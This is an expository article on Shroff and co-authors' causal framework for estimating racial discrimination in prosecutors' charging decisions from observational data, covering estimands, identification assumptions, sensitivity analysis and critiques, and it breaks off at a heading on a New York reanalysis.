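# Ravi Shroff and co-authors' causal framework for measuring discrimination from observational data

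## What it means for race to cause a decision

When police in the United States arrest someone, a prosecutor typically reads the arresting officer's report and decides whether to press charges. Researchers who want to know whether race influences that decision can seldom run an experiment on live cases. They usually have observational data, meaning records that weren't created for a study, and these cover only the people whom officers chose to arrest. If officers arrest Black people on weaker grounds than they do white people, the records already reflect that bias when prosecutors receive them.

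Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) use this charging decision as their running example in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*. They argue that researchers can still use such files to detect discrimination by the prosecutor if they specify exactly which effect of race they are measuring and have most of the information the prosecutor had. The six authors are Johann Gaebler, William Cai, Guillaume Basse, Ravi Shroff, Sharad Goel and Jennifer Hill, and *Statistics and Public Policy* published the final version in 2022. Shroff is an associate professor of applied statistics at New York University and directs its program in statistics and computational social science, according to NYU Steinhardt's *Applied Statistics and Computational Social Science*. He has a doctorate in mathematics and, according to NYU Steinhardt's *Ravi Shroff*, now works on statistical methods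 for measuring and improving the fairness and efficiency of decisions, including decisions to detain people before trial.

The usual method in this field is benchmark analysis. A researcher compares charging rates for Black and white arrestees after adjusting, usually by regression, for features of the case that bear on the decision, such as the alleged offense and the criminal record. Researchers who study lending likewise compare loan approval rates by race after adjusting for creditworthiness. If a gap remains, people tend to describe it as an effect of race.

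Statisticians commonly define a causal effect using potential outcomes, which here are the decisions a case would receive under each condition, whether or not that condition occurs. Let Y be 1 if the prosecutor charges and 0 otherwise. Every case has a Y(b), the decision if the prosecutor takes the arrestee to be Black, and a Y(w), the decision if the prosecutor takes the same arrestee to be white. The effect of race on that case is Y(b) − Y(w). Each case gets only one decision, so nobody can observe both. Researchers instead try to estimate an average effect over many cases, using decisions about different people to stand in for the outcomes they can't observe. The exact quantity they are trying to estimate is called the estimand.

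The relevant estimand depends partly on the kind of discrimination being studied. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of race, often out of animus. Disparate impact means that a policy or practice produces an unjustified racial disparity, regardless of intent. A prosecutor who charges every drug case at the same rate might not engage in disparate treatment but still enforce a drug policy with a heavy disparate impact. Gaebler and colleagues set out to measure disparate treatment.

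They name three difficulties with reading a benchmark analysis causally:

- It is unclear how to define the effect of a trait like race, which nobody can assign to a person.
- A researcher may fail to adjust for something that affects the decision and differs between groups. This is omitted-variable bias.
- A researcher may adjust for, or select on, something that race has already affected, such as an arrest. This is post-treatment bias.

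We can't tell whether an estimate suffers from either bias until we define what it is meant to estimate.

### Changing what a decision-maker perceives

The statistician Paul Holland summarized the problem in 1986 with the slogan "no causation without manipulation." He held that a cause must be something an experimenter could, at least in principle, apply to a person or withhold. Smoking meets this condition because one can imagine assigning people at random to smoke. Holland thought race did not meet it, because a person whose race was changed would no longer be the same experimental unit.

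Other methodologists, among them Judea Pearl and James Heckman, reply that something can be a cause even if nobody can manipulate it. Even if they are right, the difficulty remains in another form. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, discusses a fictional experiment in which someone edits a fetus's genes to change the future child's race. Even if this made sense, the child would lead a different life, and might never apply for the job, or meet the police officer, that the study is about. For Weinberger, the important question is whether race can vary while a person's other properties stay the same.

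Because researchers can't change a person's race, they often manipulate a decision-maker's perception of it instead. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names that were stereotypically Black or white. Résumés with white names received 50 percent more callbacks. The design assumes that the names changed employers' beliefs about applicants' race. To support this assumption, Bertrand and Mullainathan picked names from birth-certificate data and surveyed people about them. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were disproportionately African American but which respondents did not reliably perceive that way.

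Gaebler and colleagues imagine an experiment in which someone randomly changes the explicit mentions of race in a prosecutor's incident reports from "white" to "Black" or the reverse, leaving everything else alone. The resulting difference in charging rates is the causal effect of perceived race. Real studies have come close. In one field trial, researchers masked race, but did not switch it, in the police narratives that prosecutors used for actual charging decisions. In another study, prosecutors made hypothetical decisions on fact patterns in which the suspect's race varied at random.

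Treating perceived race, rather than race itself, as the cause also settles when the treatment happens. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, made this case using studies of race in death penalty trials. In their approach, the treatment begins when the decision-maker first perceives the person's race. This requires a definite decision-maker, such as a sentencing jury or a firm facing an employment suit. "The public" does not qualify, according to a blog post on the same idea, Harvard's *Causation and Manipulation, V*, because there is no one moment at which the public perceives anything.

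The charging example has two decision-makers and therefore two treatments. Gaebler and colleagues write D for the race the officer perceives and Z for the race the prosecutor perceives. M is the arrest decision, equal to 1 if the officer makes an arrest, and Y is the charging decision. The events occur in the order D, M, Z, Y. The officer forms an impression of the suspect's race, makes an arrest and writes a report. The prosecutor then reads the report, forms an impression and decides whether to charge. The arrest and the report therefore come after the officer's perception of race and before the prosecutor's. An officer may have slanted the report because of the suspect's race, but the text was fixed before the prosecutor saw it.

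In real files D and Z will almost always agree. They are distinct because one could be changed without the other, sometimes even when there is a single decision-maker. An officer might stop a motorist after glimpsing their skin tone through the windshield, then revise that impression of the driver's race after seeing the name on the license or hearing the driver speak. Police use of force is a harder case because, as Gaebler and colleagues concede, it is often difficult to imagine perceived race changing partway through one officer's series of quick decisions.

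Dean Knox, Will Lowe and Jonathan Mummolo, who study that setting, handle Holland's problem differently. In *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (2020), they treat the encounter as the unit and imagine replacing the civilian with one of another race, while the place, the time and the civilian's conduct stay the same. This avoids having to change anyone's race, and it suits a street encounter better than a rewritten document would. It is also a bigger and vaguer change, since a different civilian has a different face, voice and manner. Because the replacement is there from the beginning, the officer's decision to stop the civilian comes after the treatment. This timing explains much of their later dispute with Gaebler and colleagues over records that selective policing has already shaped.

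### Two effects of race on a charge

A potential charging decision, written Y(z, m), depends on the race the prosecutor perceives (Z) and whether there was an arrest (M). Without an arrest there is nothing to charge, so Y(b, 0) and Y(w, 0) are both 0.

The main estimand in the paper is the second-stage effect, or SATE_M (for "second-stage sample average treatment effect"):

E[Y(b,1) − Y(w,1) | M = 1]

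E stands for an average, and the bar means "among." In words, take the people whom officers actually arrested, and average the difference between the charging decision each would get if the prosecutor perceived them as Black and the one they would get if the prosecutor perceived them as white. The officer's perception does not appear. The total effect is

E[Y(b,M(b)) − Y(w,M(w))]

Here M(b) and M(w) are the arrest decisions the officer would make if they perceived the person as Black or as white. The average now covers everyone at risk of arrest, and perceived race changes before the arrest and stays changed through the charging decision.

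Five simulated people from the paper show how far apart the two can be. A 1 means yes and a 0 means no.

| Person | Perceived race | M(b) | M(w) | Arrested in fact | Y(b,1) | Y(w,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Black | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Black | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | white | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | white | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The officer arrested person 3 only because this person looked Black, but after the arrest the prosecutor would bring charges whatever the person's perceived race. Person 3 therefore adds 0 to the second-stage effect. Person 3 counts as 1 in the total effect, because a white counterpart would not have been arrested and so would never have faced a charge. The prosecutor would discriminate against person 2, but the officer would not arrest person 2 under either perception of race, so this case counts toward neither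 quantity. Across the table, the second-stage effect is 0 (the average over persons 3 and 4) and the total effect is one in five.

Someone deciding whether to retrain prosecutors or hide race from them needs the second-stage effect. The total effect measures how much looking Black to the police harms a person, and answering that question with a second-stage effect of zero would be badly misleading.

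### Where the process starts

Gaebler and colleagues think it is a mistake to treat the total effect as the real effect and the second-stage effect, which excludes people who were not arrested, as only a fragment of it. Their reason is that the total effect also begins partway through a longer process.

Suppose an officer spots people, stops some of them and arrests some of those, and a prosecutor charges some of the people arrested. The total effect above concerns people whom police have stopped, with perceived race changing just before the arrest decision. If we instead start with everyone the officer spots, the stop becomes the first-stage decision, and the arrest and charge together become the second stage. The second-stage effect is then the effect of perceived race on arrest and charging combined, among people whom police stopped. This is the same as the total effect, because the people,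 the imagined change and the final outcome are the same.

An analyst can also choose an earlier starting point. To include discrimination in the stop itself, the analyst can estimate the total effect among people the officer spots. This is the same as the second-stage effect in a larger population, people walking through the neighborhood, with being spotted as the first stage. But race may already have played a role before anyone was spotted, since the officer may be patrolling that neighborhood because of who lives there. Shroff and his co-authors argue that even birth is not early enough, because the race of a child's parents shaped the child's circumstances beforehand. If there is no moment when race is assigned, then no starting point is statistically special, and whether an arrest counts as an "intermediate" outcome depends on the starting point chosen.

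The argument is right about the definitions, but it gives a researcher no extra data. The redescribed second-stage effect is defined among people who were stopped, while the original is defined among people who were arrested, so the two generally have different values. Estimating discrimination in arrest and charging combined requires records of people whom police stopped and let go. Using only arrestees would reintroduce post-treatment bias, as Shroff and his co-authors point out. They also do not rank the starting points morally.

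### Whether race comes apart from the rest of the file

All of this assumes that one can change perceived race while the rest of the case stays the same. The Yale law professor and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the Yale philosopher Lily Hu reject the view of race behind that assumption.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, starts from the constructivist theory that slavery, colonization, immigration law, segregation and other social practices created racial categories, and that such social facts still constitute them. She argues that researchers can turn race into a clean experimental treatment only by reducing it to signs of the category, such as skin color and distinctive names. Manipulating those signs can be practical, as in the 1984 comedy sketch her title refers to, in which Murphy went around New York in white makeup.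 She objects that it misdescribes both race and what makes discrimination wrong. In her view, "discrimination" is a thick ethical concept, meaning that it both describes an act and condemns it. Establishing discrimination therefore takes more than finding that a changed sign changes an outcome. It also takes a view of what race is and of what fair treatment requires given what race is.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, apply this to Gaebler and colleagues by name. A prosecutor may well believe that Black people run a higher lifetime risk of arrest. If a Black arrestee and a white arrestee both have no prior arrests, that prosecutor will find the clean record unexpected for the Black arrestee and ordinary for the white one. If both were arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black neighborhood of Brooklyn, the white arrestee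 will seem out of place. Matching the files on paper therefore makes the two people differ in how unusual they seem to the prosecutor. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann support this with experimental psychology, including a finding that observers more readily see a push as violent when a Black person does the pushing. They also deny that one can set past discrimination aside and study only the prosecutor's share, because the prosecutor's associations with race came from past discrimination.

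Much of this is compatible with the second-stage effect as a quantity. The definition fixes the words in the file but not how the prosecutor interprets them. If reading "Black" changes how the prosecutor understands "no prior arrests," and that changes the charge, the change is part of Y(b,1) − Y(w,1). The effect of perceived race therefore includes any change the perception causes in the prosecutor's thinking. It excludes how the arrestee came to have that record and what the arrestee's life would have been as a member of another race. Gaebler and colleagues say explicitly that they do not measure the long-term discrimination that criminal histories reflect.

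The objection is more serious for the step from an estimated effect to a conclusion about discrimination. Prosecutors might be somewhat hostile to Black arrestees but also discount their prior arrests, knowing how heavily police patrol Black neighborhoods. The two tendencies could cancel and leave an effect of zero. Someone who thinks fairness requires the discount would say the prosecutors still discriminate, because the hostility remains. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raise a similar puzzle about a study that finds higher charging rates for white arrestees than for Black arrestees with the same records. They think discrimination can be tested, but they want researchers to state and defend the theory of equal treatment that a given comparison relies on.

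Weinberger accepts that race is a social construct but still defends the experiments, arguing that they manipulate a signal. Ordinary experiments randomize the treatment so that it no longer depends on its usual causes. But an employer could infer nothing about race from a name chosen without regard to it, so the résumé experimenter chooses the name the applicant would plausibly have had as a member of the other group. Weinberger compares this with art. The value of an authentic painting is a matter of social convention, and nobody can turn a forgery into an original to see how the price changes. But one can list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. That tests the effect of authenticity without implying that authenticity is just a catalogue description.

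He also criticizes Greiner and Rubin, arguing that perceived race cannot replace race throughout a causal model. An employer's perception today did not affect an applicant's qualifications, but earlier racial discrimination may have. This is a fair limit on the idea, though it matters little for the second-stage effect, which concerns one person reading one file.

Weinberger's more important restriction is that the experimenter must be able to isolate the signals. He describes a restaging of a 2016 US presidential debate with the genders swapped, in which actors copied the candidates' words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male "Clinton" more than they had disliked the original, partly because he smiled so much. It is unclear whether the actor should have smiled less, as a male politician might. If every gesture means something different in a man and a woman, there is no end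 to what the experimenter would have to change, and the causal question no longer makes sense. A charging file is much closer to a résumé than to a televised debate. But it may contain a name and an address as well as a stated race, and if those details suggest otherwise, a prosecutor who reads "white" may not believe it, so changing the stated race would not be enough to change the perceived race.

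Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* that neither defense goes far enough. They argue that the same problem arises when perceived race replaces race, since perceiving race is bound up with perceiving names and schooling. And Weinberger has to classify all such features as signals of race and none as parts of it, which amounts to giving up the thicker constructivism that created the problem.

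Mossé and colleagues' own solution separates causal relations from constitutive ones. Suppose a bird has learned to peck at red things. An object's redness causes the pecking, but being crimson doesn't cause the object to be red, because crimson is a way of being red. One can therefore paint the object without directly changing the bird's behavior, but one cannot turn it from red to blue and keep it crimson. Causal models require modularity, meaning that one can intervene on each variable separately, so a single model cannot include both "crimson" and "red." Mossé and colleagues therefore use a detailed model with shades, a coarse model with colors, and a mapping between them that they call an alignment. The coarse model is a legitimate abstraction if changing a shade and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then changing the color. They similarly treat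 race as a coarse variable over finer ones such as appearance, ancestry, name, schooling and social position. This makes precise an earlier proposal by Maya Sen and Omar Wasow, who described race as a "bundle of sticks." A changed name can then count as a change in race, and race can be a cause even though social facts constitute it.

This is a good answer to the charge that causal models cannot represent race at all if it is socially constructed. It works for the bird because the bird pecks at every shade of red, but employers may respond less uniformly. Changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a résumé shifts the race a reader would infer, and so does changing "Harvard" to "Howard," a historically Black university, but the two edits could easily have different effects on callbacks. If they do, race has no single effect until someone decides which changes count and how to weigh them. Mossé and colleagues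 say this decision is partly moral, which concedes a good deal to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann. They illustrate it with the US Supreme Court's *Bostock* case, about an employer who fired a gay man. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Both sides used a counterfactual, and no statistical fact could settle which comparison was right.

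The second-stage effect likewise depends on a chosen comparison, between a file that describes a Black arrestee and the same file describing a white one. Treating a difference in prosecutors' decisions on the two files as discrimination assumes that prosecutors owe the same decision to people with the same report and the same record. Gaebler and colleagues take this premise from the legal idea of disparate treatment, as they understand it, and do not argue for it.

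## How to estimate discrimination at one decision

The arrest files record only one of each arrestee's two potential charging decisions. Gaebler and colleagues set out two conditions under which decisions about other arrestees can stand in for the missing one.

### Subset ignorability and overlap

The main condition is subset ignorability:

Y(z,1) ⊥ Z | X, M = 1, for z = b and z = w

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of," and X stands for the recorded features of the case other than race, such as the alleged offense and any prior convictions. Among arrestees with the same X, those whom prosecutors actually perceive as Black and those they perceive as white would need to be charged at the same rate if prosecutors instead believed that everyone was white. The same must hold if prosecutors believed that everyone was Black. This condition can hold even if prosecutors discriminate among these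 arrestees, as long as the two groups don't differ in other ways that affect the decision.

Missing witness statements can violate this condition. Suppose prosecutors read statements that the researcher never receives, and white arrestees' cases include them more often. If a statement makes a charge more likely, the cases against white arrestees will be stronger than those against Black arrestees who look identical in the researcher's data, so comparing the two groups will understate any discrimination against Black people. This omitted-variable bias would not arise if prosecutors ignored the statements or if both groups' cases included them equally often.

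The features in X should also be determined before the prosecutor perceives race. A prosecutor's note about an arrestee's credibility would not qualify, because the prosecutor's impression of race may have influenced it.

The other condition is overlap. For every combination of features x that occurs in the files,

Pr(Z = z | X = x, M = 1) > 0, for z = b and z = w

Overlap requires every kind of case to have some chance of involving a Black arrestee and some chance of involving a white one. It fails if police arrest only Black people for a certain offense, because the files then contain no evidence of how prosecutors treat white people accused of it. A researcher can drop that offense, but the estimate then applies only to the remaining cases.

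Researchers can check overlap in the data, but not subset ignorability, because it concerns decisions that prosecutors never made. Recording more about each case makes subset ignorability more believable, but it also divides the arrestees into smaller groups, some of which may contain only one race and so lack overlap.

Neither condition requires officers to make arrests fairly, or the researcher to know why they made them.

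### From the definition to an estimate

Gaebler and colleagues prove that under these two conditions, the arrest files are enough to determine the second-stage effect (Theorem 4 in the preprint, Theorem 1 in the journal version). The proof starts from the effect's definition, E[Y(b,1) − Y(w,1) | M = 1], and takes three steps.

1. Condition on X. Sort the arrestees into groups with the same recorded features, find the average effect in each group, and weight it by the group's share of all arrestees. This is only arithmetic and needs no assumption.
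2. Condition on Z. Within a group, the average of Y(b,1) covers everyone, including white arrestees, for whom nobody observed it. Subset ignorability allows the researcher to use the average among Black arrestees alone, because the two averages are equal. The average of Y(w,1) among white arrestees likewise serves for the whole group. Overlap guarantees that both averages exist.
3. Replace potential outcomes with observed ones. If the prosecutor perceived an arrestee as Black, Y(b,1) is simply the decision the prosecutor made.

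The result is

SATE_M = Σₓ (E[Y | Z = b, X = x, M = 1] − E[Y | Z = w, X = x, M = 1]) · Pr(X = x | M = 1)

where Σₓ means a sum over all the groups. Everything on the right-hand side appears in the arrest files. To estimate it, the researcher takes the difference between Black and white charging rates in each group and averages these differences, weighting each group by its size. Statisticians call this a stratified difference in means:

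Δ = Σₓ (nₓ / n) · (c_bx − c_wx)

Here n is the number of arrestees, nₓ is the number in group x, and c_bx and c_wx are the charging rates for Black and white arrestees in that group. The standard error, which measures how far chance alone would typically move the estimate, is

SE = √( Σₓ (nₓ / n)² · [c_bx(1 − c_bx) / n_bx + c_wx(1 − c_wx) / n_wx] )

with n_bx and n_wx the numbers of Black and white arrestees in the group.

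The following invented figures for 1,000 arrestees show the calculation, with prior conviction as the only feature.

| Prior conviction | Black arrestees charged | White arrestees charged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (600 people) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 10 points |
| At least one (400 people) | 210 of 300 (70%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 10 points |
| Everyone | 290 of 500 (58%) | 180 of 500 (36%) | 22 points |

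The raw gap is 22 percentage points. Much of it arises because 60 percent of Black arrestees have a prior conviction, compared with 20 percent of white arrestees, and prosecutors more often charge people who have one. The adjusted gap is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 10 points. Its standard error is about 3.3 points, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 17 points.

Real files have dozens of features, so most groups would be tiny and the estimate very noisy. Researchers therefore usually fit a regression, such as the linear probability model

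E[Y | Z, X] = β₀ + β₁Z + β₂X

β₁ is the estimated effect, where Z is 1 for Black arrestees and 0 for white arrestees. This model assumes that each feature adds a fixed amount to the chance of a charge and that the racial gap is the same in every kind of case. It also gives 10 points on the invented figures, because the gap is 10 points in both groups. If the gap were 20 points among people without a conviction and zero among the others, the stratified estimate would be 12 points and the regression estimate 12.8, because regression gives extra weight to groups with a more even racial mix.

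### Why biased arrests need not spoil the estimate

Gaebler and colleagues tested both methods on simulated data, where they could compute the true effect. Their simulated officers see whether a person is dealing drugs, decide whether to make an arrest, and write a report on whether the person was dealing. Officers are 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person who behaves the same way, and 10 points more likely to report that a Black arrestee was dealing. Prosecutors see only the arrestee's race, any past drug conviction and the officer's report, and are 20 to 40 points more likely to charge an arrestee who is Black.

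The researchers simulated 25 settings by combining five levels of bias in arrests with five in charging. For each setting, they generated 10,000 datasets, each with 100,000 people whom police encountered. When the analysis included the officer's report, the estimates centered on the true effect, and the 95 percent intervals contained it 94 to 96 percent of the time. When the analysis left out the report, the intervals contained the true effect only 1 to 30 percent of the time, and the estimates were too low on average in every setting.

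The estimates were too low because more of the simulated white people were dealing (30 percent, compared with 20 percent of Black people) and because officers arrested Black people on weaker grounds. White arrestees therefore tended to have more damaging reports, which gave prosecutors more reason to charge them, and the analysis couldn't account for this difference.

The coverage figures make the error look bigger than it is. When the true effect is 20 points, the published settings imply that leaving out the report lowers the estimate by about 1.6 points with the mildest arrest bias and a little over 2 points with the most severe. The datasets are large enough to make the intervals very narrow, so even a small error usually puts the true effect outside them. Still, when the report is left out, more arrest bias makes the estimate worse.

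Once the analysis includes the police report, bias in the arrests no longer distorts the estimate, because the analysis accounts for what the prosecutor knows. Suppose an officer truthfully reports that a white man was dealing and falsely reports the same about a Black man with the same record. The prosecutor reads the same words in both cases and has no other information. If prosecutors charge Black arrestees more often across many such pairs, neither the innocence of some of them nor the officers' reasons for arresting them can explain the difference. The officers have still done harm, but the second-stage effect doesn't measure it. Gaebler and colleagues note that only extreme bias would defeat the method, for example if officers arrested no white people at all and overlap failed.

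The simulation assumes that prosecutors know only what is in the file, so it can't show whether this is true of real prosecutors. A prosecutor who calls the officer, or knows which officers exaggerate, has information that the researcher would also need to estimate discrimination.

### Charging decisions in one county

Gaebler and colleagues then applied the method to felony arrests from 2013 to 2019 in a large, unnamed US county. The race analysis covers 25,918 cases, 14,686 with Black arrestees and 11,232 with non-Hispanic white arrestees. The gender analysis covers 34,871 cases. The data include criminal history, the alleged offenses, the place and time of the incident, whether it involved a weapon, a gang or an elderly victim, and whether there was body-camera footage. The county appears to have recorded Hispanic people as "white," so the researchers used surnames to infer who was Hispanic.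 The race variable therefore approximates the race prosecutors perceived.

To check overlap, Shroff and co-authors estimated each arrestee's propensity score, here the probability that someone with those case features is Black (or, in the gender analysis, male). Nearly all the scores were well away from 0 and 1, so they kept every case. They then fitted a linear probability model.

| Comparison | Raw charging rates | Adjusted difference | 95% interval |
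|---|---|---|---|
| Black vs. white arrestees | 51% vs. 50% | −0.8 points | −1.8 to 0.2 |
| Male vs. female arrestees | 51% vs. 45% | +2.5 points | 1.4 to 3.7 |

Prosecutors thus charged Black arrestees about as often as white arrestees with similar cases, and charged men slightly more often than similar women. The model also predicted decisions well. Given one case that prosecutors charged and one that they didn't, it would assign the higher probability to the charged case 86 percent of the time. This is reassuring, but it doesn't establish subset ignorability, because factors the model omits could still differ by race. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that prosecutors had some information that the dataset lacks, such as forensic evidence. The features they list also don't include the text of the officer's report, whose absence biased the simulated estimates.

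### How strong a missing factor would have to be

To find out how much such omissions could matter, they used a method from Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*. Imagine an unrecorded factor U, such as the strength of the forensic evidence. Adding U to the regression could change the estimated effect by at most

SE × √df × √( R²_Y · R²_Z / (1 − R²_Z) )

SE is the standard error of the original estimate, and df, the degrees of freedom, is roughly the number of cases. R²_Y is the share of the remaining variation in charging that U would explain, after accounting for race and the recorded features. R²_Z is the share of the remaining variation in race that U would explain. If U is unrelated to charging or to race, the corresponding R² is zero, and so is the bias.

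Nobody knows these values for an unrecorded factor, so Gaebler and colleagues used recorded features as a guide. They removed one set of features at a time from the regression to see how much it had explained. A missing factor comparable to criminal history, or to whether the case involved a weapon, could not change the sign of either estimate. One comparable to the alleged offense, or to the district of the incident, could easily change the sign of the race estimate and would come close to changing that of the gender estimate. The alleged offense is related to race as well as to charging. For example, robbery accounts for about 10 percent of the Black arrestees' cases and 5 percent of the white arrestees'. In the most extreme comparison, a missing factor as strong as all the recorded features except the offense could produce a race effect of more than 13 points.

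These reference points may be too low, because Gaebler and colleagues appear to have inserted the values for a recorded feature directly into the formula. Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett warn in *sensemakr*, a tutorial on software for the method, that doing this can seriously understate the bias from an equally strong missing feature. By the tutorial's formulas, the correction is small for weak features and grows with their strength, so the comparison with criminal history probably still holds, but the 13-point figure may be too low.

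Gaebler and colleagues conclude that perceived race and gender have "limited effects" on charging in this county. Their interval and the formula imply that a factor explaining about 1 percent of the remaining variation in both race and charging would bring the race estimate to zero. (For gender, the figure is about 2 percent.) A stronger factor could reverse the sign of the race estimate, but that is not a good reason to reject their conclusion for race, because a change from −0.8 to, say, +0.5 would still leave a limited effect.

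Statistical significance is a poor guide too. Tsao, Perry and Cinelli (2024), in *On the minimum strength of (unobserved) covariates to overturn an insignificant result*, studied how strong a missing variable must be to make an insignificant estimate significant. They found that greater precision alone is rarely enough, so the variable usually has to move the estimate. For a given ratio of estimate to standard error, a weaker variable can do this in a larger sample. In the charging data, adjusting for a factor that explains roughly 2 percent of the remaining variation in both race and charging could produce a statistically significant effect against Black arrestees, though that effect might be only about 1 point.

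It is more useful to ask how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to hide an effect large enough to matter, such as 5 points against Black arrestees. By the same formula, a factor equally related to race and charging would have to explain about 7 percent of the remaining variation in each. That is a fairly demanding requirement, but the strength of the evidence might explain far more of the variation in charging. If it explained 30 percent, it would need to explain less than 2 percent of the remaining variation in race to hide the same effect. A racial difference in evidence of that size is easy to imagine in a county where officers arrest Black people on weaker evidence. Prosecutors who ignored race would then charge Black arrestees less often, so equal charging rates could conceal discrimination.

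The study therefore shows no sign of a large race effect, but it can't rule out a moderate one. "Limited effects" is a reasonable guess that depends on the missing evidence being fairly evenly balanced between Black and white arrestees, and Shroff and his co-authors say they rely on expertise and intuition at this step. Research elsewhere offers some support. They report that the experiment with hypothetical cases found no racial bias in charging and that the field trial with masked narratives found little. An observational study in San Francisco found that prosecutors charged white people slightly more often than similar Black people. However, a study of nearly 40,000 people in the federal system found that prosecutors' use of charges with mandatory minimum sentences was a major source of racial disparities in sentencing, so a result from one county can't be assumed to hold in another office.

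### Equal charging rates and unequal burdens

Even a correct estimate of zero would not establish whether the county's charging policy was fair. The data include 1,637 cases in which police accused a Black or non-Hispanic white person of possessing controlled substances. Prosecutors filed charges in 748 of them, or 46 percent, at nearly the same rate for both races. Yet 464 of the 748 people charged, or 62 percent, were Black, far more than the Black share of the county's population.

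Since the charging rates were nearly equal, the imbalance must already have been present among the people arrested. Gaebler and colleagues consider the result an unjustified disparate impact to the extent that prosecuting drug crimes doesn't serve the community's goals. Whether it does depends on what the prosecutions achieve, which the 62 percent figure doesn't measure.

In a later study, *Racial bias as a multi-stage, multi-actor problem* (2023), Grossman, Nyarko and Goel measured both kinds of discrimination in the same 4,809 cases, drawn from ten years of pretrial detention decisions in one federal district court. They first ran the usual disparate-treatment regression, adjusting for all the case features they could observe. The release rate for Hispanic defendants was 4 percentage points lower than that of similar white defendants (standard error 2 points). The difference between Black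 and white defendants was not significant.

They then adjusted only for a score estimating the risk that a defendant would miss court or endanger the public, because those risks are the main legal justification for detention. The Hispanic–white gap in release was now 6 percentage points overall and 13 points at the initial hearing. The overall gap is close to the earlier estimate of 4 points, given the standard errors. The two adjustments give much more clearly different results for prosecutors' requests for detention, which largely determined the outcome of the initial hearing. Prosecutors sought to detain Hispanic defendants 12 points more often than white defendants with similar risk scores, but only 3 points more often after adjusting for all case features.

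Part of the explanation is a federal law that entitles prosecutors to a detention hearing when a defendant faces certain charges, including many drug charges. Hispanic defendants were 15 percentage points more likely than white defendants of similar risk to face such a charge. A regression that adjusts for the charge compares defendants whom the law treats alike, so it leaves out any disparity the law creates. Researchers measuring disparate impact call this included-variable bias. For disparate treatment, adjusting for the charge is normally right, since the charge is a reason for the decision other than race. It would be wrong if the prosecutor's perception of race had already influenced the charge, because the charge would then not be fixed before the treatment.

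Part of the risk-adjusted disparity could be explained by things judges and prosecutors know about a defendant's risk that the score leaves out, such as gang membership. The score could also make the disparity look smaller than it is. It was built from recorded violations, so if the authorities catch Hispanic defendants more often for the same conduct, it will overstate their risk.

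## When the records were already selected by race

Much research on race and policing uses records of stops. An officer first decides whether to stop someone, then whether to search them or use force, and there is usually no record of people who weren't stopped. In 2019 the economist Roland Fryer used police records to study force, and reported racial bias in less severe uses of force but none in lethal encounters. The economists James Heckman and Steven Durlauf objected that analyzing only encounters that ended in detention is "a classic route to selection bias." In *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (2020), Knox, Lowe and Mummolo worked out how this selection affects the estimates.

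### Four kinds of encounter

They group encounters by what the officer would do with a white civilian and with a minority civilian in the same situation. Statisticians call these groups principal strata.

| | Would stop a white civilian | Would not stop a white civilian |
|---|---|---|
| **Would stop a minority civilian** | Always stop (e.g. assault) | Minority-only stop (e.g. jaywalking) |
| **Would not stop a minority civilian** | White-only stop | Never stop |

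Knox and colleagues think white-only stops are rare or nonexistent, and assume there are none. Under that assumption, every stop of a white civilian is an always-stop encounter, one in which the officer would stop a civilian of either race. Stops of minority civilians include both always-stop encounters, such as assaults, and encounters in which the officer would stop only a minority civilian, such as jaywalking. Nobody can tell with certainty which are which, because the records don't show what the officer would have done with a white civilian.

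This invented example uses force rates from a hypothetical scenario in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (2020), their later reply to Gaebler and colleagues. Police encounter 200 minority and 200 white civilians. Half of each group are committing assault and the other half are jaywalking.

| | Minority civilians stopped | White civilians stopped | Force if minority | Force if white |
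|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 100 | 100 | 100% | 50% |
| Jaywalking | 100 | 0 | 25% | 10% |

The stop records show force against 125 of 200 minority civilians (62.5 percent) and 50 of 100 white civilians (50 percent), a gap of 12.5 points. The true second-stage effect is 38.3 points, the weighted average of a 50-point effect in the 200 assault stops and a 15-point effect in the 100 jaywalking stops. The naive comparison misses two thirds of the discrimination because officers seldom use force against the jaywalkers, which lowers the minority average.

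If there are no white-only stops and the two groups' encounters are otherwise alike, some algebra gives the size of the error:

naive gap − SATE_M = −ρ · [(1 − π) · δ_m + π · δ_w]

Here ρ is the share of minority stops that are minority-only, and π is the minority share of all stops. δ_m is the rate at which officers would use force in always-stop encounters minus the rate in minority-only ones if the civilian were a minority, and δ_w is the same difference if the civilian were white. In the example, the error is −0.5 × (⅓ × 75 + ⅔ × 40), or about −25.8 points. The error shrinks smoothly toward zero as officers make fewer minority-only stops, or as the rates of force in the two kinds of stops get closer.

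Recording the offense solves only part of this problem. The researcher can then compare white and minority people stopped for assault and find the correct 50-point gap. But the records contain no white jaywalkers, so overlap fails and the effect among jaywalkers remains unknown. In real data, an always-stop may differ from a minority-only encounter in the officer's suspicion or sense of threat, which forms record poorly. Both kinds of stop can then appear under the same offense, and the data will seem to have overlap even though the people stopped are not comparable.

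### The New York reanalysis

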